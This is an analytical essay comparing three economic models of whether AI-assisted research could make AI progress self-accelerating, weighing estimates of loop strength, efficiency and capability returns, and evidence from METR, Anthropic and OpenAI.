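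The comparison figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and staff asked about Claude Mythos Preview reported producing four times as much as without AI. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold increase is about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The product of the three terms is then about 0.56, so the loop would have to be about 1.8 times stronger to sustain itself.

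Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The calculation also combines a survey about one model with the ECI score of another. People's output is also only one input to research. If labour has a weight of one third and experimental compute two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill assumed for OpenAI, quadrupling labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per ECI point.

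An average over 16 points can also hide a rising trend. Cunningham and colleagues expect recent points to raise research productivity more than earlier ones, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Research productivity would meet the threshold if it doubled in fewer than 4.5 ECI points. In Anthropic's later Slack polls, reported productivity doubled within a few months, but METR considers those polls very weak evidence.

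Another estimate of the unknown term uses the trade-off between better AI researchers and more of them. Older research on trading training compute against inference compute implies that one ECI point is worth roughly 15 to 30 per cent more inference compute. If the company divides its budget efficiently, multiplying this figure by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers gives the effect on research effort. For one ECI point to raise research effort by 15 per cent, that share would have to be about half if the point is worth 30 per cent more inference compute, and the whole budget if it is worth 15 per cent.

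No company has published this share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. When an input grows this fast, the estimated returns to research fall unless efficiency also grows faster. Cunningham and colleagues left this input out because they thought its share of spending was still small.

The threshold also depends on how fast efficiency has grown. With Anson Ho's guess of tenfold growth a year, the returns to research rise to 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent, below the estimated 9. But tenfold growth does not fit the value of 6.5 for the effect on capability. Together with 4.5-fold growth in training compute, the two would imply a gain of about 25 ECI points a year, while the actual trend was about 15. An effect of 9 points per tenfold increase in effective compute does fit tenfold growth, and it gives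 a threshold of 12 per cent. A higher estimate of efficiency growth therefore lowers the threshold less once the effect on capability is adjusted to match.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

The loop depends only on abilities that help AI research, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. They distinguish these from broad capabilities, which matter for the rest of the economy. If narrow capabilities improve fast enough, efficiency can accelerate even though broad capabilities don't.

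For example, suppose that after every doubling, efficiency grows 15 per cent faster, but each percentage gain in efficiency adds 19 per cent less to broad capability. Since 1.15 × 0.81 is about 0.93, broad capability grows about 7 per cent more slowly after each doubling, even though research on training methods is accelerating.

Training data could produce such a gap. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that an AI system can write large numbers of mathematics problems, keep those whose answers check out, and use them to train the next model. This works less well when checking an answer is as hard as finding it. Naam likewise expects AI to become superhuman in easily checked fields, such as formal mathematics and parts of programming, without acquiring superhuman judgment elsewhere. The ECI combines both kinds of ability in a single score. METR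 warns that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check. The recent acceleration may therefore be mainly in narrow capabilities.

The division is not permanent. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system optimizing for benchmark scores could discover how to learn from very few examples. Such a method would quickly improve broad capabilities as well.

### Growth spurts

AI is probably better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose training consists of two processes that each take half of the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them:

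| Efficiency of the improved process | Overall efficiency | Overall gain from a further 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.20% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.01% |

Overall efficiency cannot double, however much the one process improves, because the other process still uses as much compute as before. Progress speeds up for a while and then stalls, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. The same happens when a process is close to its limit, such as code that already uses most of a chip's capacity.

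Some experimental evidence points to such a pattern. METR had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model also used in ablation experiments. METR interviewed human contributors and estimated that their labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up. An agent found its first improvements much more cheaply, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that agents quickly use up the improvements that are easy to find. The curve comes from a single agent run on a small model, so it is weak evidence of how far a better agent would get.

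They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making trained models run faster, and less with designing new types of model. If AI helps little in finding improvements as large as the transformer, a period of rapid growth could end long before efficiency reaches any physical limit.

### More AI labour or more tasks

Tadepalli keeps the Jones equation but replaces its single quantity of research labour with many tasks. People can do all of them and AI systems can do some share, and he measures capability by that share. Efficiency is the amount of work that one unit of inference compute produces on the tasks AI systems can do. The tasks complement each other, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another.

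A version with moderately strong complementarity (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5) has a simple formula. Let a be the share of tasks AI can do, L the human labour and X the AI labour, measured in human researchers. If people work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, research output is

R = 1 / (a²/X + (1 − a)²/L)

When there is too little AI labour for all the tasks AI can do, people take over some of them, and output is simply L + X. With human labour set at 1, this gives:

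| AI labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 93 | 926 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |

Improving efficiency alone increases AI labour, which moves a developer down a column of the table. If AI can do only half the tasks, research output never rises above 4, because people still have to do the other half. Improving capability alone increases the share of tasks AI can do, which moves a developer along a row. With AI labour at 1, output stays at 2 however large that share is, because the same compute has to cover all of those tasks. Large gains require increases in both.

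Tadepalli therefore replaces r with two ratios. The first, efficiency returns, is the number of times AI labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, with physical compute fixed. The second, capability returns, counts doublings of the ceiling in the table's last row in the same way. A software intelligence explosion requires both to exceed 1.

### Efficiency returns of 1.07

Tadepalli estimates efficiency growth from four sources. The rates are natural logarithms of the yearly factors:

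| Evidence | Factor per year | Rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, adjusted for hardware | 3.2 | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Compute for initial training on text | 2.7 | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Compute for image classification | 2.5 | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Ablation experiments, only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1 | 0.09 | 1/6 |
| Weighted average | 2.5 | 0.92 | |

Only the price of reaching a fixed score measures inference efficiency. But the price data cover only a few openly available models over about a year and a half, so Tadepalli added the three estimates of training efficiency.

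Research staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, a continuous growth rate of 0.86. Dividing the efficiency growth rate of 0.92 by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research multiplies the amount of AI labour by about 2.1.

The efficiency returns are only just above the threshold, and reasonable changes to the inputs raise or lower them. Without the ablation estimate, the returns are 1.26. Counting experimental compute as a research input raises the denominator to 1.15 and lowers the returns to 0.80.

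Even if 1.07 is right, acceleration would begin slowly. Once efficiency is the limiting factor and AI does nearly all the work, each doubling of efficiency would take about 4 per cent less time than the one before. The reduction would be slightly smaller if researchers duplicate each other's work. After ten doublings, the next would still take almost two thirds as long as the first.

### Capability returns of 3.45

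No public list shows which AI research tasks AI systems can do. Tadepalli therefore infers the growth of their share from METR's time horizons, assuming that an AI system can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer:

1. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a yearly rate of 1.93.
2. Software accounts for 46 per cent of that growth, or 0.89. The rest comes from more training compute, which a software intelligence explosion would not have.
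3. Long tasks become rarer as a power of their length. With the estimated exponent of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. The human-only share therefore shrinks at a rate of 1.31 × 0.89 = 1.16, to less than a third of its size each year.
4. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, the ceiling on research rises at a rate of 1.16/0.39, or about 3.
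5. Dividing by the growth of research staff, 0.86, gives capability returns of about 3.45.

Each doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling on research output about 11-fold. Actual output grows much less because there isn't enough AI labour to reach the ceiling.

The estimated capability returns are well above 1, but the evidence for this is limited. Tadepalli estimated the exponent of 1.31 from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including all tasks over one hour lowers the exponent to 0.52 and the capability returns to about 1.4. Using the slower growth of horizons since 2019 would lower the returns to 0.9.

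OpenAI's internal records are a more serious challenge. Naam reads them as showing that the length of research tasks the company's models can do without help stayed flat during the first seven months of 2026. If that is right, capability returns would have been close to zero in that period, though the tasks may have become harder.

### What 49 per cent means

To see how uncertain the result is, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the six inputs from ranges based on published estimates:

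| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The 49 per cent is the share of combinations that meet both conditions, not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. Tadepalli chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, without claiming that they show how likely each value is. Wider or narrower ranges would give a different percentage without any new information about AI. The data also describe past AI development, and the model leaves out several things that could decide the outcome.

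The finding that efficiency has the lower return of the two is more robust, as efficiency was the limiting factor in 80 per cent of the simulations. The rate of efficiency growth accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while the other five inputs together account for 24 per cent. No simulation produced an explosion when efficiency growth was in the slowest fifth of its range, but 85 per cent did when it was in the fastest fifth.

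The model also excludes full automation, because people in it always keep some share of the tasks, however small. It therefore cannot replace the single-measure models for a period in which AI does every task.

### Naam's case for a much weaker loop

In September 2026, Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argued that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He credits the model of Cunningham and colleagues for his chart of the loop's strength. His argument runs roughly as follows:

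1. AI is already superhuman in some fields where machines can check the answers, but this does not make it superhuman at research in general.
2. AI research is harder for models than benchmarks suggest. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86 per cent of the time. Anthropic's models led or collaborated on over 90 per cent of its research tasks but completed none autonomously.
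3. Each further improvement takes more research, because ideas become harder to find.
4. Keeping up the current pace therefore takes exponentially more resources, and better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown.
5. The help that AI now gives researchers is too small to overcome these diminishing returns.

The 86 per cent matters because research projects consist of many steps. If a day's project had 32 such tasks in a row and any single failure ruined it, the models would complete less than 1 per cent of projects unaided. Agents that notice and correct their mistakes would do better.

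A gap of 5 to 10 times is plausible in the model of Cunningham and colleagues if labour counts for only a third of research effort. A fourfold increase in staff productivity then gives a loop strength of 0.19, which would have to be about 5 times higher to reach 1. If productivity only doubles, the strength is 0.09 and would have to be about 11 times higher. The large difference from the figure of 1.8 can therefore come entirely from how one converts staff productivity into research effort.

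Economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas support part of this argument. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, they find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and better data or a conceptual breakthrough could change his conclusion.

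### Acceleration without an explosion

Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks later, is the strongest evidence against that view. Its central estimates imply that AI assistance alone had made progress on Anthropic's benchmark index about 1.7 times as fast.

A faster pace does not mean that the loop is self-sustaining, however. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, a loop of strength S below 1 still amplifies progress that comes from growth in compute and staff. Each gain leads to a further gain S times as large, then S² times, and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − S). With constant elasticities, the pace of capability growth eventually settles at that multiple of what it would be without feedback:

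| Strength of the loop | How much stronger it would have to be | Pace compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 5 times | 1.25 times |
| 0.42 | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.56 | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |
| 0.9 | 1.1 times | 10 times |

METR's estimate therefore suggests a loop strength of about 0.42, higher than Naam's but still well below 1. This rough figure is too high if a sudden jump in staff productivity has temporarily raised the pace, and too low if recent improvements have not yet had their full effect. The estimate also shares the weaknesses of METR's benchmark comparison.

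A feedback loop below 1 is not necessarily reassuring. As the last row shows, progress at 0.9 would be ten times as fast as without feedback, although it would still depend on growth in compute and staff.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, raises a different objection. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics and competitive programming, where results can be checked and AI went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. Automated researchers would also work about ten times as fast as people and never stop, so each would do roughly 50 times as much work a week. If he is right, the value of an ECI point could rise abruptly, and averages from the past two years would be of little use in predicting it. But progress would speed up by less than 50 times if each idea has to wait for an experiment.

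After METR's report, several forecasters predicted earlier dates for automated AI research. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks they should have done so months before, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said. He also says that small changes in the rate of acceleration can greatly change when things happen, so any single estimate of the feedback loop is a poor basis for predicting a date.

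### Why the three disagree

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Tadepalli | Naam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | ECI score | Share of research tasks AI can do | Mainly research tasks done without help |
| Stage of automation | Recent models, with people doing much of the work | AI does nearly all tasks | Models of 2026 |
| Result | 0.56, below the threshold of 1 | 1.07 and 3.45, both above 1 | Loop 5 to 10 times too weak |

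The most important difference is the stage of automation. Both analyses put the returns to research close to 1. Cunningham and colleagues multiply this by the small amount of research that an efficiency gain adds today. In Tadepalli's model, people's share of the tasks keeps shrinking until 1 per cent more efficiency adds almost 1 per cent more research. The two results are compatible because the loop can be too weak now and strong enough later.

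Cunningham and colleagues also divide progress differently from Tadepalli. If a new model writes better code for the same cost, its ECI score rises, and they count the improvement as capability. Tadepalli counts it as efficiency because AI could already do that task. He assumes that, within a task, doing excellent work is interchangeable with doing adequate work more cheaply. His finding that efficiency is the likely bottleneck therefore leaves open that models need to do better work, not just cheaper work. Even an AI system that chose research directions better than any person would count as more efficient under his definition. The price of a fixed benchmark score would probably not reflect such an improvement, so his estimate may leave out part of what he defines as efficiency.

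The data also come from different periods. Tadepalli's efficiency estimates start in 2012, his staff figures in late 2022, and the horizon trend in 2023. The figure of 9 per cent per ECI point comes from models released since February 2025, and Naam's research-task data cover January to July 2026. Older data will understate the current feedback if AI assistance began to matter only in late 2025, but newer data may overstate it if benchmarks have since become easier to train for.

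All three models leave physical compute out of the feedback loop, but they treat experiments differently. Cunningham and colleagues include experimental compute in research effort, while Tadepalli models only the compute that runs AI researchers. Whether this omission matters depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) does not settle this, because it estimates an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 in one version and about zero in the other.

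Tadepalli's model also lacks a minimum generation time, and in it any software intelligence explosion makes technology infinite within a finite time. Adding a minimum, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* does, would rule that out even if both returns stayed above 1.

Companies could settle some of these questions with their own data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, or using AI labour to make such a trial cheaper. The least expensive option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.
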